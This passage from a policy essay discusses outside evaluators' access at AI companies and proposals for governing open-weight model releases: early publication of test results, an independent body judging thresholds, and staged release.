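Outside evaluators could notice that a company isn't fully keeping its promise sooner than a prosecutor could. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto the reports, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

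In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Much of what employees see | What falls within each agreed scope |
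| What they may publish | Their own reports, with narrow redactions | Their own reports, with confidential material removed and possible delays |
| What they may block | No announced power to stop a release | No announced power to stop a release |

This improves on 2025, when Stelling and colleagues found no company that promised to let evaluators publish without interference. An evaluator with METR's access could see the testing details needed to tell whether a promise was never triggered or the developer bent it.

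Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, METR can only publish. That may be enough for a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw if a report causes alarm. But if OpenAI delayed a report until after it had released a model's weights, the report would come too late to prevent the release.

No company whose strategy depends on open weights is known to have a comparable arrangement. DeepSeek lets outside experts join its ethics committee when DeepSeek thinks it necessary. Meta has hired an outside company, Irregular, for particular tests, which is different from letting evaluators see how executives reach a decision. OpenAI's assessors might examine its next open-weight model, if their agreed scopes allow it.

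The American government's AI review programme is nominally voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. Open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, may therefore get less government scrutiny before release than models a company can switch off.

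### Why the check has to come first

If a court finds that a company released a hosted model in breach of its framework, it can order the company to withdraw the model or restrict its use. If the company released open weights, the court can fine it and perhaps stop its next release, but the first model stays in circulation, so the penalty helps only if the threat of it deters the company from releasing the weights.

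SB 53 does not solve this timing problem. A developer must publish its summary of the risks "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can release the summary and the weights together. The law also does not require a developer to publish a change to its framework before relying on it. The developer could loosen a threshold, publish the weights the next day and give its reasons within 30 days of the change.

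The EU's Code comes closer, since a signatory normally sends the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market, though sending a report does not mean waiting for approval. Özcan and colleagues add that, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release, the Code steers them towards earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

### Publishing the evidence early

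The simplest remedy would be to require every developer to publish its full test results some weeks before releasing the weights, as Meta could have done with Muse Spark Open. The results would have to include those from copies retrained to be dangerous.

Open-model developers can fairly object that delay is expensive, because rivals move so quickly that a model could look outdated after a month. They can reduce the loss by selling access to the model while they wait, and the wait need not be longer than the delays Z.AI and Meta accepted in 2026.

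The cost of testing is a stronger objection for small developers, which may not be able to afford the experiments OpenAI ran. A rule could exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already available, but it would need a fixed upper limit to stop small increases from adding up. Developers would have to keep some details private, because a full account of how to make a model dangerous would help attackers.

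Another objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. Reviewers can address this by testing the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too, so the risk of removal is no reason to leave them out. That is true but understates the difference, since closed models have other protections.

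### Letting someone else judge the threshold

A company that publishes its evidence still decides for itself whether the model it wants to release has crossed the threshold. The most direct solution is to give that decision to an outside body. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests for open models, working with specialists in biology and chemistry. They suggest that the institutes could also work with security agencies, which have classified knowledge of real threats.

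MacCarthy goes further, arguing that governments should ban models that fail a mandatory review. Critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread worldwide within minutes. He answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. Enforcing a ban this way would probably reduce casual use, but it would do much less against a determined group, which needs only one copy and can run even Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers. A ban is much easier to enforce before publication, when the developer has the only copy.

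Advocates of open models worry most about who would hold the power to block releases. Zuckerberg's argument that concentrated control is itself dangerous applies strongly to a government office that could forbid any release. Such an office might favour large companies that know its staff, or block a model for political reasons. Closed developers would also benefit if the office kept free competing models off the market.

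A narrow mandate would answer part of this objection. The outside body could decide only whether a retrained copy had crossed a threshold published in advance, give its reasons by a fixed deadline, and allow the developer to appeal. It would not judge whether the model was politically desirable or good for competition. Officials would still have real power, but the developer, which has the most to gain from a favourable answer, would no longer make this decision.

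The review would also work only where the law applies, so a Chinese developer could publish a model that an American reviewer had rejected. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China on a few shared dangers and to make access to the American market depend on passing the review.

### Opening a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer delay choosing between publishing the weights and keeping them private for good. The developer could first host the model, then let approved researchers download the weights, and publish them only if no serious danger appeared. Özcan and colleagues compare the middle step to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to vetted users. Researchers who do not need the weights could work with the model in a closed computing environment.

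The middle step, sharing weights only with selected recipients, is the most fragile. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. One careless or dishonest recipient can make a limited release public, so developers should not share a model this way if its publication would be catastrophic.

Özcan and colleagues accept that running such a system requires ongoing funding and staff, and that some models may become too capable for any safe form of open release. Most of the world might then never have its own copy of the strongest models. For people who see open weights as protection against concentrated power, this is the proposal's most serious drawback, and better testing cannot remove it. Staged release can prevent a developer from publishing a dangerous model by mistake, but if the model does prove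 dangerous, somebody still has to keep the weights private for as long as the danger lasts.
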